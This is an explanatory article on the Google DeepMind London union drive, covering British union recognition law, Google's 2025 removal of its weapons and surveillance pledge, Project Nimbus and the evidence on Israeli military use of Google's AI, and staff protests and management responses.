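# The 2025 union drive at Google DeepMind in London

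## Who the staff are and how a union gains rights in Britain

The union drive at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI research laboratory, became public in April 2025, when the Financial Times reported that about 300 London staff were seeking to join the Communication Workers Union (CWU). They objected to Google's removal of a pledge against AI for weapons and surveillance, and to its contracts with Israel, including the Project Nimbus cloud deal. In May 2026 the CWU and a second union, Unite, asked Google to recognise them as the staff's bargaining representatives, and Google declined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which relays reporting by WIRED, the two unions took their claim on 12 November 2026 to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), the public body that can order an employer to recognise a union. On 1 December, Steinhorn wrote in *DeepMind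 Employees Have Leverage* (2026) that staff would vote "soon" but gave no date. Google DeepMind does not yet recognise any union.

### The laboratory and the unions

DeepMind began as a London start-up. Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with its other large AI research group, Google Brain, in 2023. DeepMind has its headquarters at King's Cross and develops Gemini, Google's family of AI models. Google belongs to the holding company Alphabet.

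Estimates of the number of London staff differ slightly. In May, Fortune (2026) reported around 1,000 people tied to the London office. Bot Mutiny says the claim covers roughly 1,000 staff in "product-focused roles", while Steinhorn puts the whole office at 1,200. These figures are consistent if the claim leaves out part of the office, but that is a guess. Google employs roughly 7,000 people across Britain, according to a news summary by Ground News.

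The CWU is best known for representing postal and telecoms workers. The DeepMind members belong to its branch for the technology industry, United Tech and Allied Workers (UTAW). Unite is one of the largest unions in the country, with members in many industries and a London branch for digital and technology workers.

### Membership, votes, recognition and ballots

Press coverage of the drive has often failed to distinguish between four different events, which has caused most of the confusion about how far the staff have got.

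An employee in Britain can join a union without the employer's permission or knowledge. Members get advice and support, but their membership does not oblige the company to negotiate. The reports of April 2025 describe people seeking to join a union, but no further steps.

A union can also poll its own members, as the Communication Workers Union (CWU) did in spring 2026. The union announced in *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) that DeepMind employees in its UTAW branch had voted by 98% to seek recognition. Only members took part, so the figure shows how strongly existing members supported recognition but is poor evidence of opinion across the laboratory. A Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune in the same month that "there has been no vote to unionize". Both statements were accurate because they referred to different groups of voters.

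An employer recognises a union when it accepts, voluntarily or under legal order, that the union bargains for a defined group of staff, called the bargaining unit. The unit includes people who never join the union, and whatever the union negotiates applies to them too.

A recognition ballot is a secret vote of the whole bargaining unit, including non-members, which the CAC orders when it needs to find out whether staff want the union. No such ballot has yet taken place at Google DeepMind. If the claim succeeds, the unions will bargain for the staff in the unit. These staff can already join a union, so Bot Mutiny is mistaken when it writes that success would make about 1,000 of them "qualify for union membership".

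The first reported request for recognition at Google DeepMind came in May 2026, more than a year after the first news of the drive. The Central Arbitration Committee's *CAC Outcome* (2025), published on 21 November 2025, records an earlier application by the same unions, Unite and the CWU, against Google UK Limited. That application had not led to recognition by May 2026, when the spokesperson told Fortune that neither Google DeepMind nor Google UK had a recognised union.

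### From the first letter to the ballot

A union's power to force recognition comes from Schedule A1 of the *Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992*. The schedule, which Parliament added through a later Act, took effect in June 2000 and applies in England, Scotland and Wales. The Central Arbitration Committee's guide *Statutory Recognition* explains each stage of the process for applications the committee receives from 30 October 2026 onward.

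The union must first send the employer a letter that identifies the union, defines the bargaining unit and states that the request is made under Schedule A1. The employer then has 10 working days to answer. If it agrees, the union is recognised without the CAC's involvement. If it refuses or doesn't answer, the union can apply to the CAC once the 10 days are up. An employer can also refuse but offer to negotiate, which adds 20 working days, or more if both sides agree. Google did this in May 2026, as Reuters reported in *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026). It proposed talks through Acas, the public service that mediates between employers and unions. If the union rejects such an offer or leaves it unanswered for 10 working days, it cannot apply to the CAC.

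Applying costs nothing. A panel of three takes the case: the CAC's chair or a deputy, someone with experience of representing employers, and someone with experience of representing workers. Within 5 working days the employer must respond and hand over a list of everyone who was in the proposed bargaining unit on the day the application arrived. The panel has 10 working days, which it can extend, to decide whether to accept the application. It checks, among other things, that:

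- the employer has at least 21 workers;
- the union holds an official certificate of independence;
- at least 10% of the bargaining unit belong to the union;
- no existing recognition agreement covers anyone in the unit, with a few exceptions;
- the CAC has not accepted an application from the same union for substantially the same unit in the past three years.

If the employer disputes the membership figure, a CAC official compares the union's list of members with the employer's list of staff and reports only the totals, so Google would not learn from the check who had joined.

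If two unions apply separately for units that share even one worker, and each has 10% of its unit in membership, the CAC must reject both applications. That gives the CWU and Unite a strong reason to apply jointly, although joint applicants must show that they will cooperate and, if the employer wishes, negotiate together. The three-year rule may also matter, given the earlier claim against Google UK. The Central Arbitration Committee's *Application under Part 1 of Schedule A1* (2026), the form for new claims, requires unions to declare any previous application for the same or a similar unit. Still, most applications get past this stage, according to the Central Arbitration Committee's *2025/26 Annual Report* (2026).

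Once the CAC accepts an application, the union cannot apply again for substantially the same unit for three years, even if it withdraws. But it can now send material to staff through an independent intermediary, at its own expense, and it has 5 working days to ask for access to meet them. From this point neither side may use threats, payments for votes or other "unfair practices" to influence the result.

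If the two sides disagree about who belongs in the bargaining unit, they have 20 working days to settle it with the CAC's help. If they can't, the panel decides, normally within another 10 working days. It considers where people work, what both sides want and whether the unit would be small and fragmented, but the need for effective management takes priority over these. An employer who thinks one laboratory makes no sense as a separate unit would argue that at this stage. If the unit changes, the union has to pass the 10% test again in the new one.

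If more than half the workers in the unit are union members, the panel then normally declares the union recognised without a ballot. It must still hold a ballot if good industrial relations call for it, if a significant number of members credibly tell the CAC that they do not want the union to bargain for them, or if the circumstances in which people joined raise doubts about what they want. There is also a ballot if half the unit or fewer are members. An independent body runs the ballot at the workplace, by post or both, and the employer and union share the cost. A union that loses must wait three years before trying again for the same unit.

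If the sides contest the unit and every fixed period runs to its end, the ballot comes about 70 working days after the application. For a claim made on 12 November 2026, that would mean a ballot in late February 2027, though the rules often allow extensions, so it could be later. Agreement on the unit would bring the date forward. A recent CWU claim for recognition at an Apple shop in Cambridge took over a year. The union applied on 15 May 2025, and the Central Arbitration Committee's *Recognition Decision* (2026) ended the claim on 1 June 2026 by declaring that the union was not entitled to recognition.

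### The 2025 Act and a unit of 1,000

The Employment Rights Act 2025, which became law on 18 December 2025, made the procedure considerably easier for unions. Its two most relevant changes took effect on 6 April 2026, according to the Central Arbitration Committee's *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026). A union no longer has to show at the outset that most of the bargaining unit would probably support recognition. In a ballot, it now needs only a majority of the votes cast. Previously, as the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) explains, at least 40% of everyone in the unit also had to vote in favour, so each abstention worked against the union.

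The application of November 2026 falls under the new rules. Under the CAC guide, only people who were in the unit on the day the application arrived can vote. This is meant to stop employers from diluting a union's support by hiring during the process, according to *Trade Union Recognition*, a summary of the Act by the law firm Thompsons. The restriction could make a real difference at a laboratory that recruits steadily.

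If the bargaining unit has 1,000 people, the unions need 100 members in it to apply. A group of about 300, the size given in the April 2025 reports, would be three times the number required if all of them belonged to the unit. Under the old rules, the unions would also have needed evidence, usually a petition, that at least 501 people were likely to favour recognition, which was a much harder test to meet.

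In the ballot, the number of "yes" votes needed depends on turnout:

| Votes cast | "Yes" votes needed now | "Yes" votes needed under the old rules |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 151 | 400 (impossible) |
| 500 | 251 | 400 |
| 700 | 351 | 400 |
| 900 | 451 | 451 |

In a unit of 1,000 people, the old 40% rule required at least 400 yes votes. This made a difference only when fewer than 798 people voted, because at higher turnouts a majority was already at least 400. Steinhorn's sources among the staff hope that over half of a 1,200-person office will vote and that most of those will vote yes. If 601 people voted, 301 yes votes would now be enough, while the old law would have required 480. That turnout would help the unions' standing with management, but the law no longer requires it.

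The Act lets ministers lower the membership threshold further, to as little as 2%, which would be 20 people in this example, but the CAC's current guide gives 10%. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the government has yet to consult on the figure and plans to introduce electronic voting in 2027.

### What an employer has to bargain about

A union that wins recognition through the CAC has the right to negotiate on pay, hours and holidays. It can negotiate on other subjects only if the employer agrees. The two sides first try to agree on a method for negotiating, and if they fail the CAC imposes one. An imposed method is legally binding, so a court can order an employer to follow it, and an employer who ignores the order is in contempt. But the court enforces only the procedure, and neither side has to accept the other's terms. If the CAC has imposed the method, the employer must also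 consult the union about training.

This limit matters to the drive because the organisers want staff to be able to refuse work on certain projects for ethical reasons, above all on technology for automated killing, Steinhorn reports. Her sources say management now argues that staff can legally negotiate over holiday pay and hours, but not over which contracts or technologies they work on. Google described the scope of bargaining in similar terms when it turned the unions down. A spokesperson said it had declined "to bargain collectively on pay, hours and holiday", according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026).

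Management's argument is right about what the CAC can compel, but Google is free to agree to discuss military work. The unions would have to win that agreement by persuasion or pressure, because a ballot victory alone would not secure it.

### Earlier unions at Google

Google employees had organised before, mostly without recognition. In the United States, staff announced the Alphabet Workers Union in January 2021, with support from the Communications Workers of America. It was open to all employees and contractors, and planned to collect dues and elect a board (Eidelson, 2021, *Google employees unionize, escalating tension with management*). The company did not recognise the union, so it could campaign for its members but had no general right to bargain for Google's workforce.

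In Britain the main impetus came from the job cuts of 2023. An organising committee supported by Unite and the CWU pressed Google to follow the legal minimum standards for mass redundancies, and activists delivered letters of concern with hundreds of signatures, according to the Communication Workers Union's *Google Workers*. The two unions then launched a joint campaign for recognition across Google UK in August 2024 (Unite, 2024). Unite's *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched* lists complaints about layoffs, reorganisations, pay, performance reviews and grievance procedures. These are much closer to what a recognised union can bargain over than the DeepMind staff's objections to military work. Unite's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* told staff that, under the old rules, the organisers had to show the CAC majority support, which is hard in a workforce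 of thousands.

In November 2026, Google agreed to let a third union, Prospect, meet and recruit staff at its British sites, including King's Cross (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*). A recent change in the law had entitled unions to enter workplaces. Google has not agreed to bargain with Prospect.

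## The decisions staff objected to: the dropped pledge and the contracts with Israel

The DeepMind drive, unlike earlier union campaigns at Google's British offices, grew out of two decisions about how Google uses the laboratory's work. In February 2025, Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance. It had also been selling cloud computing to the Israeli government since 2021, under a contract that the war in Gaza made far more contentious among staff.

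### Project Maven and the 2018 pledge

The promise came out of an earlier staff revolt. In September 2017 Google signed a contract with the US Defense Department for Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone surveillance footage. The Pentagon used the analysis in its targeting work, according to Fortune (2026). Diane Greene, then head of Google's cloud business, was trying to break into the government cloud market, as Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) explains.

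The contract became public in March 2018. According to The Intercept (2018), thousands of employees protested in an open letter that Google had no place in "the business of war", and more than 700 academics called on the company to end the contract. The Intercept reported nearly a dozen resignations, while Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, wrote of "dozens". On 1 June Greene told staff that Google would let the contract lapse in March 2019.

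Six days later Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, published the company's AI Principles. Google set out seven objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias, and then four kinds of AI application that it would not design or deploy:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm, although Google could accept a material risk of harm if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed it;
- weapons, and other technologies whose main purpose or implementation is to injure people or directly facilitate injury;
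- surveillance technologies that break international norms;
- technologies whose purpose conflicts with generally recognised principles of human rights and international law.

The pledge allowed some military work. In the same announcement, Google promised to keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare and search and rescue. The weapons exclusion depended on a technology's principal purpose, so it arguably did not cover a general-purpose tool that an army bought. Google also kept the right to change the pledge, and the version of its *AI Principles* in force in May 2024 ended with a warning that "this list may evolve".

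When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's leaders obtained a broader commitment that their technology would never be used for military or surveillance purposes, TIME reported in August 2024. They also hoped that an independent ethics board would govern how Google used the technology. The board met only once, and Google soon replaced it with the company-wide AI Principles. In 2021 the laboratory's leaders tried to win more autonomy but failed.

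### The rewrite of February 2025

On 4 February 2025 Google published a new version of its *AI Principles* without a list of excluded applications. The document now has three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. It does not contain the words "weapon", "surveillance" or "military".

| Subject | 2018 text | 2025 text |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Google will not design or deploy them | No mention |
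| Surveillance | Google will not design or deploy technologies that violate international norms | No mention |
| International law and human rights | Google will not pursue technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles | Google will use oversight and due diligence to align its work with those principles |
| Harm in general | Google will accept a material risk only if the benefits substantially outweigh it | Google will develop and deploy AI where the likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks |

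The general test for harm hardly changed, because the 2018 version already let Google weigh benefits against risks. But staff lost the exclusions on weapons and surveillance, which applied regardless of a project's benefits. Employees who could once argue that a project belonged to a forbidden category now have to argue that Google weighed the benefits and risks wrongly, usually without seeing the information management used.

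Critics can still hold Google to its commitment on international law. The American digital rights group EFF argued in 2026 that even the revised Principles require the company to take "proactive action" over its Israeli contract. Google stands by the new text. Its *Our AI Principles* page had the same wording in December 2025, and Google (2026) wrote in its February responsibility report that the Principles continued to guide its work.

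Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, published the company's defence in Google's *Responsible AI*. They argued that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology that billions of people use, and that frameworks issued since 2018 by the G7, the International Organization for Standardization and several democracies gave companies common standards to work from. They also argued that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should together build AI that, among other things, "supports national security".

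Hassabis and Manyika promised that Google would stay consistent with international law and human rights and would assess whether the benefits of specific work substantially outweighed the risks. They said it would also consider whether a project needed custom research or relied on widely available technology. They did not mention the promises they were dropping. When the news agency AFP asked about the change, a spokesperson referred it to the blog post, according to Fortune (2025).

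Only the geopolitical argument directly concerns weapons. It has some merit, because if democratic states need capable AI for their defence, a leading laboratory that refuses to help could leave them worse off. But the 2018 Principles already let Google do much other work with armed forces. The argument therefore justifies deleting the list only if Google wanted to be free to do something on it, and Hassabis and Manyika did not say what that might be. They also did not explain why a democracy would need surveillance technology that violates international norms.

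Staff also objected to how Google made the decision. A DeepMind employee, writing anonymously on ZNetwork in May 2026, complained that it came "without any input from DeepMind's safety and responsibility team", whose job is to guide ethical uses of the technology. Several hundred employees signed a petition against the change, which the writer says Google ignored. The claim about the responsibility team comes from one employee. It is compatible with DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis, having defended the rewrite, because the complaint is only that the specialists had no say.

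### What Google sold to Israel

In 2021, Google and Amazon jointly won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply the Israeli government with cloud computing and AI tools. Israel's Ministry of Finance led the tender, and Pichai has described the project as a request for proposals from that ministry. But the ministry's own description names the Ministry of Defense and the Israel Defense Forces among the partners, KQED reported. In 2021 the ministry announced that the project would serve "the government, the defense establishment and others".

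Google has given reporters much the same answer about Nimbus for years. It says Israeli ministries run their work on its commercial cloud and agree to its Terms of Service and Acceptable Use Policy. It also denies that the contract is meant for highly sensitive or classified work, or for "military workloads relevant to weapons or intelligence services". This wording would still allow a great deal of military use, because it describes the contract's purpose rather than everything the customer does with it. One DeepMind employee who signed a protest letter in 2024 told TIME that the statement was "so specifically unspecific that we are all none the wiser".

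The claim about the terms of service is less well supported. The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024) draws on a 63-page Israeli overview of the contract and an internal Google email. According to the overview, only the "Adjusted Terms of Service" apply, and the government may make "any use of any service" in the supplier's catalogue. In the email, from December 2020, the Google lawyer Edward du Boulay warned executives that the contract would be non-negotiable and that Israel could change it unilaterally.

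Yet when staff asked Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, in October 2024 how the company reconciled Nimbus with its AI Principles, he assured them that Google's own policies covered everything on its public cloud. A spokesperson told The Intercept that "nothing has changed" and would not discuss the adjusted terms, which Israel's finance ministry calls confidential. Google's standard terms forbid uses that can cause death or serious injury, but outsiders cannot tell whether the adjusted version keeps that rule.

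If Google cannot enforce the rule, this may matter little. Globes' *Amazon, Google communicate with Israeli gov't through secret code* relays a joint investigation by the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on leaked documents. According to the documents, Google and Amazon are not allowed to suspend Israel's access even if it breaks their terms of use, and they agreed to warn Israel, through coded payments, when they hand its data to a foreign government.

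Two state-owned weapons makers, Israel Aerospace Industries and Rafael, must buy any cloud services they need through Nimbus unless they obtain an exemption, according to the tender document cited in The Intercept's *Israeli Weapons Firms Required to Buy Cloud Services From Google and Amazon* (2024). The document does not show what they bought or from which company. Rafael said in 2023 that it had begun moving some "unclassified" work to Amazon. Google repeated its usual statement and declined to answer specific questions.

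### How DeepMind's work reaches an army

A military can use DeepMind's models without a contract with DeepMind. Google Cloud sells customers access to Gemini through Vertex, a platform for applying AI to their own data, and DeepMind researchers may not know who those customers are. According to TIME, Google has sold cloud software that includes DeepMind's technology to governments and militaries, including Israel's Ministry of Defense. One employee told the magazine that working on military AI "isn't really our decision any more".

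Several employees told TIME that, for privacy reasons, Google has limited insight into what government customers do on its infrastructure. That would make it hard to catch a customer breaking the rules. It also weakens Google's assurances about how those customers use its tools.

The evidence that the Israeli military uses Google's cloud is strong, but the evidence that it uses DeepMind's models, or that it uses either of them to choose targets, is much weaker. Critics of the contract often make these three claims without distinguishing them.

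### The evidence on military use

Several independent sources show that the Israeli military is a Google Cloud customer, and Google's standard statement does not contradict them. Training materials that The Intercept obtained in 2022 identified the Ministry of Defense as a future user. In April 2024 TIME reported a direct contract under Nimbus to supply the military with cloud and AI services. The commander of the army's computing unit also confirmed that the army had used cloud storage and AI services from civilian technology companies, in a talk to military and industry personnel. According to EFF, the slides carried the logos of Google Cloud, Amazon and Microsoft. The commander's remarks are good evidence because they come from the customer, but the logos do not show which company supplied the AI or what the army did with it.

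In January 2025, the Washington Post reported on internal Google documents about the Israeli military's access to the company's AI tools. Soon after the war began in October 2023, an employee in Google's cloud division escalated requests from Israel's defence ministry for more access, according to Middle East Eye's *Google facilitated AI tools for Israeli military during war on Gaza*, which summarises the Post's report. The ministry urgently wanted to expand its use of Vertex, and one employee warned that Google could lose the business to Amazon if it did not provide more access. Further requests followed in spring and summer 2024, and documents from as late as November 2024 indicated that the military was using Google's AI tools and had asked for Gemini.

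These documents show that Google staff handled the military's requests during the war and knew whom they were helping, which makes it hard to regard the military as an incidental user of a government-wide account. All of this happened while the 2018 pledge was still in force. However, the documents do not show what the ministry did with the tools, and its use of Vertex does not prove that it used DeepMind's models, because customers can run other AI on the platform. Middle East Eye describes a request for Gemini but does not say that Google granted it. JNS oversimplifies when it reports that Google "rushed" both Vertex and Gemini to Israel after the Hamas attack. Google declined to comment on the Post's findings.

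The most specific evidence about Gemini appeared in February 2026, when the Post reported on a former employee's complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. According to The Jerusalem Post, the complaint concerns a 2024 request to Google's customer support, allegedly sent from an Israeli military email address. The sender's name matched that of an employee of CloudEx, an Israeli technology company that the complaint calls a military contractor. The sender was using Gemini to analyse aerial footage and reported that it sometimes failed to identify drones, soldiers and other objects. Google's support staff made suggestions and ran internal tests before the problem apparently resolved itself.

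If the documents are authentic, someone with a military email address tried Gemini on footage of military interest and got help from Google. The complaint links the footage to operations in Gaza but gives no specific evidence for this. It also does not show that the analysis worked well enough for anyone to rely on it. Anyone can submit such a complaint, so the filing is not a finding by the regulator. The DeepMind employee who wrote for ZNetwork therefore overstates the case in saying that the whistleblower "confirmed" staff suspicions about Gaza.

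Google did not deny that the support request existed. A spokesperson said that staff had given only standard help-desk information and that the account spent less than "a couple hundred dollars" a month on AI products, "which makes any meaningful usage of AI impossible". But a bill that small does not rule out a useful trial. Google's separate video-analysis service is free for the first 1,000 minutes and then costs 15 cents a minute, so $200 would pay for about 22 hours of footage on top of nearly 17 free hours. That is very little for an army, and Gemini has its own pricing.

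No published document shows the Israeli military selecting targets with Gemini or through Nimbus. The Post had earlier reported, according to Middle East Eye, that the military generated thousands of targets with Habsora, an internal AI tool. When the Financial Times broke the news of the union drive in April 2025, it was unclear whether Israeli forces were using commercial technology for this purpose or developing their own, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Hundreds of Google DeepMind employees trying to obstruct technology deals with Israel*. One engineer in the drive told the newspaper that staff were "putting two and two together". Their conclusion was an inference from the contract, the war and the reported use of AI in targeting.

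The reported use closest to targeting involves Google Photos, a consumer service. The Intercept cites a report that the military used the service's facial recognition to compile a "hit list" of Palestinians. Google would not say whether it allowed this. Even if the report is right, it does not show that the military used Nimbus or Gemini.

### "Administrative purposes"

Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, tried to reassure staff at a meeting in June 2024. According to notes that TIME saw, she told them that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weaponry or mass surveillance, and that Google Cloud's terms legally bound its customers. Eight months later, Google deleted the published pledge behind the first assurance. The Intercept's documents also cast doubt on whether those terms bind Israel.

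Management later told staff that Israel used the technology only for administration, according to a DeepMind employee who rejects that answer. Even if the work serves only "administrative purposes, as leadership has repeatedly told us", the employee said in Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*, "it is still helping make genocide cheaper, faster and more efficient". Another employee said in The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026) that many colleagues felt "betrayed".

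The employee who spoke to Computer Weekly accepts management's factual claim for the sake of argument but denies that it settles anything. An army needs payroll, logistics and data storage to fight, so on this view a supplier of office software shares responsibility for the war. Someone who objects only to AI in weapons has good reason to want better evidence about targeting. In the employee's view, such evidence would make the case worse, but its absence does not excuse the sales. Restoring the 2018 pledge would not meet this objection, because Google signed the Nimbus contract and served the Israeli military for years while the pledge was in force.

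## How London staff organised in 2025 and how Google answered

Before DeepMind staff turned to a union, they tried to persuade management directly. They wrote to the laboratory's leaders in spring 2024 and asked questions at staff meetings, but got little in return.

### The letter of May 2024

Nearly 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter, dated 16 May 2024, calling on the company to drop its contracts with armed forces. TIME, which saw a copy and broke the story that August, put the signatories at about 5% of DeepMind's total headcount, which implies a workforce of roughly 4,000 across all its offices. They asked the laboratory's leaders to:

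- investigate allegations that militaries and weapons makers were using Google Cloud;
- end military users' access to DeepMind technology;
- set up a new body to prevent military customers from using it in future.

The signatories named no army and wrote that the letter was "not about the geopolitics of any particular conflict". But they linked to TIME's report on Google's contract with the Israeli military, and to articles alleging that Israel used AI for mass surveillance and to choose targets in Gaza. They argued mainly from Google's AI Principles, which still ruled out weapons at the time, and wrote that they believed DeepMind's leaders shared their concerns. They had reason to think so, because DeepMind's leaders had obtained a promise against military use when Google bought the company.

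They also wrote that Google's standard statement on Project Nimbus "does not deny the allegations that its technology enables any form of violence".

Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, responded for management at the June staff meeting with her assurances about weaponry, mass surveillance and Google Cloud's terms, and said she was proud of Google's record on safe and responsible AI. Her response met none of the requests. The signatories were worried about technology Google Cloud was already selling, but her promise was about what DeepMind would design or deploy. By relying on the cloud terms, she in effect declined to cut off military customers, who could stay if they followed the rules.

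Four people with knowledge of the matter told TIME in August that Google had still done none of the three things. One complained of "no meaningful response from leadership". The Jewish Chronicle reported that people involved in the letter also met management, which turned down their requests.

### The 2025 petition

In February 2025 Google rewrote its AI Principles and removed its rules on weapons. This weakened the argument of the 2024 letter, in which staff had accused the company of breaking those rules.

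Several hundred employees signed a petition asking Google to reverse the decision. One of its organisers was a DeepMind engineer who lost his job that autumn, according to *Google facing court for retaliation against Gaza whistleblower* by Foxglove, a British campaign group supporting his legal case. Foxglove gives neither an exact number of signatures nor a date, so it is unclear whether the petition came before or after staff approached the CWU.

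The petition failed, since Google has not restored the list of excluded uses. A DeepMind employee told The National (2026) that management had ignored "a couple of petitions", each with hundreds of signatures. When staff raised the subject at company meetings, the employee said, they got "non-answers that the corporate comms team had come up with". This is one person's view, and an organiser's supporters would probably share it, but it closely resembles what TIME's sources said about the 2024 letter.

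### The Financial Times report

On Saturday 26 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that about 300 Google DeepMind staff in London had been seeking to join the CWU "in recent weeks". Reuters relayed the story the same day. *DeepMind UK staff plan to unionise and challenge deals with Israel links* (Christy, 2025) noted that Google, DeepMind and the union did not immediately answer questions from Reuters.

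Three employees involved in the drive told the newspaper that media reports of Google's dealings with the Israeli defence ministry had caused "disquiet" among staff, according to The Jewish Chronicle's summary of the story. Employees were also unhappy that Google had removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance. At the time, Google was pressing DeepMind to find more commercial uses for its research, which made it harder for staff to see the laboratory as separate from Google's sales business.

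One engineer, unnamed by the newspaper, said staff had come to think that technology they were developing was being used in the conflict in Gaza. The engineer called it "cutting-edge AI that we're providing to an ongoing conflict" and added, "People don't want their work used like this." The engineer also said colleagues felt "duped". A year earlier, the letter's signatories had written that they trusted their leaders to share their concerns.

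Tech Monitor attributes a milder remark to the engineer, that staff were "increasingly uncomfortable" with possible military uses of their work. The Jewish Chronicle and two other outlets that quoted the Financial Times at the time do not include this remark, so it is safer not to rely on it.

The Financial Times also saw correspondence showing that five people had left DeepMind in the previous two months over the company's involvement with Israel and its change of policy on defence, according to a Middle East Eye report carried in Radiance News' *Google DeepMind UK Staff Move to Unionise* (2025). That period began in late February, a few weeks after Google published the new Principles. Five departures are very few for a laboratory of this size. But the evidence for them includes documents as well as organisers' accounts, and people who leave a job at a leading AI laboratory on principle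 give up much more than people who sign a petition.

### What the figure of 300 counts

The 300 employees were seeking to join a union but had not voted on anything, and the reports do not show how many had become members by April 2025. Tech Monitor describes them more loosely, as employees who had been "involved in discussions". The Financial Times attributed the number to people familiar with the matter, and the people it interviewed about the drive were taking part in it. Organisers are best placed to know how many colleagues have expressed interest, but they also benefit from a large number.

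The share of London staff that the 300 represented is uncertain because headcounts differ. Slashdot's *Google's DeepMind UK Team Reportedly Seeks to Unionize* quotes a figure of 2,000 staff in Britain from the technology site TechCrunch, which would make the share 15%. The Communication Workers Union wrote in May 2026 of "over 1,000 workers" at the London offices, which would make it almost 30%. Steinhorn's figure of 1,200, from December 2026, would make it 25%.

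DeepMind is unlikely to have lost 800 or more people in Britain between these dates, since Steinhorn reports that it has not laid anyone off in years. The figures more likely cover different groups, for example with or without Google staff who work alongside the laboratory, but no source includes an explanation. The figures suggest that between a seventh and a third of the London staff had shown interest in joining.

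That was a substantial minority for an industry with few union members, but well short of a majority on any of these headcounts. Google could have agreed to recognition without a vote, so Tech Monitor was wrong to write that recognition would require a majority vote among all 2,000 British employees. If Google had refused, the old test of likely majority support would have applied, and the organisers would have needed about 200 more supporters in a unit of 1,000, or about 700 more in a unit of 2,000.

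The nearly 200 signatories in 2024 and the 300 prospective members in 2025 are not comparable, so the difference doesn't show growth of 50%. TIME measured the signatories against DeepMind's entire workforce, and some of them may have worked outside Britain, while the 300 were all in London. Signing a letter to one's own management is also a different commitment from joining an outside organisation and paying its subscriptions.

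### What the organisers planned in spring 2025

One worker described the organisers' plan to the Financial Times. If Google recognised the union, staff would ask to meet management and press it to cut its defence deals. If that failed, they would consider striking, Middle East Eye reported. Tech Monitor also described industrial action as a last resort that staff might consider if management did not engage with their concerns.

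In April 2025 a strike was possible, but only after a series of events that had not begun. Reports from that month contain no mention of a strike ballot, a date or "research strikes", a tactic that staff discussed publicly only in 2026.

The union drive had much the same aim as the letter of May 2024. People involved in the letter had already had meetings without union recognition, but they had no way to put pressure on management once it said no. A union could organise a collective refusal to work, which a laboratory that competes for scarce researchers has reason to fear.

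The plan's weakness was that it depended on recognition, which Google could refuse. Even if the union won recognition through the Central Arbitration Committee, it could not make the company negotiate over defence deals. Tech Monitor reported that organisers were framing the campaign around transparency, workplace rights and ethical oversight. These aims were broader than ending particular contracts and could appeal to colleagues who had no settled view on Israel.

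### Google's statement

A Google spokesperson told the Financial Times that the company's approach "is and has always been to develop and deploy AI responsibly". The spokesperson said Google encouraged "constructive and open dialogue with all of our employees" and that its staff in Britain and elsewhere had long belonged to "employee representative groups, works councils and unions". According to Middle East Eye, the spokesperson also said that Google complied with its AI Principles, but that the landscape had changed since the 2018 pledge.

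None of these remarks dealt with the contracts with Israel. The comment about a changed landscape addressed the dropped pledge and summarised the argument that Demis Hassabis and James Manyika had published in February. The assurance about the AI Principles meant less than it had in August 2024, when a spokesperson told TIME the same thing and the Principles still ruled out weapons.

The spokesperson's remarks about unions were accurate, but the spokesperson did not say whether Google would bargain with one, which was what the organisers wanted to know.

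Google had said more about the contracts in 2024. Its standard statement on Nimbus and Ibrahim's answer to staff were incomplete, but both included factual claims that employees and reporters could check. Google's response to the union drive contained no such claims, only a general commitment to dialogue.

### Dialogue inside the laboratory

Two employees who criticised Nimbus inside DeepMind later in 2025 have described how managers responded. Both are in open conflict with the company, and outside sources support only parts of their accounts.

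Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, returned from maternity leave in August 2025 to a team that looks for socially beneficial uses of AI. She worked on running electricity grids with less energy. She wrote to her immediate colleagues to ask how they could work on "AI for good" and "not even talk about Project Nimbus", according to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026). openDemocracy, a news site that Breese also reports for, has seen the letter.

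In it, Liguori described Google as "officially recognized and listed" as complicit in genocide. She was probably referring to a July 2025 report by the UN special rapporteur on Palestine, which named Google's parent company, Alphabet, among the firms supplying Israel with technology. Special rapporteurs are independent experts, so the report carries some authority, but it is not a ruling by a court or the UN as a whole.

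Liguori says that she asked to discuss Nimbus at a team meeting and that a senior manager refused. She then posted links to news articles on internal channels. She says posts containing the word "genocide" were deleted under a policy against "aggressive language". As she describes it, this rule made it difficult to share much of the published criticism of Google's contract, including the UN report, because the word was central to that criticism, though a company can reasonably moderate how its staff talk to each other. Steinhorn reports that Liguori supported the union effort and resigned in October 2026.

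### The engineer who distributed flyers

The engineer who had helped to organise the petition went further than Liguori, using internal forums, emails and flyers to question Google's services to the Israeli military. Google's human resources staff then called him in.

Accounts of what they told him differ slightly. Computer Weekly's *Google AI engineer claims dismissal for opposing tech sales to Israel* reports that they "actively discouraged" him from criticising the change to the AI Principles or linking the company to Israel's conduct in Gaza. Foxglove, although it supports him, says more cautiously that he came away with "the strong impression" that Google discouraged such messages. He has apparently not claimed to have received an explicit instruction, which would be stronger evidence that Google was suppressing criticism.

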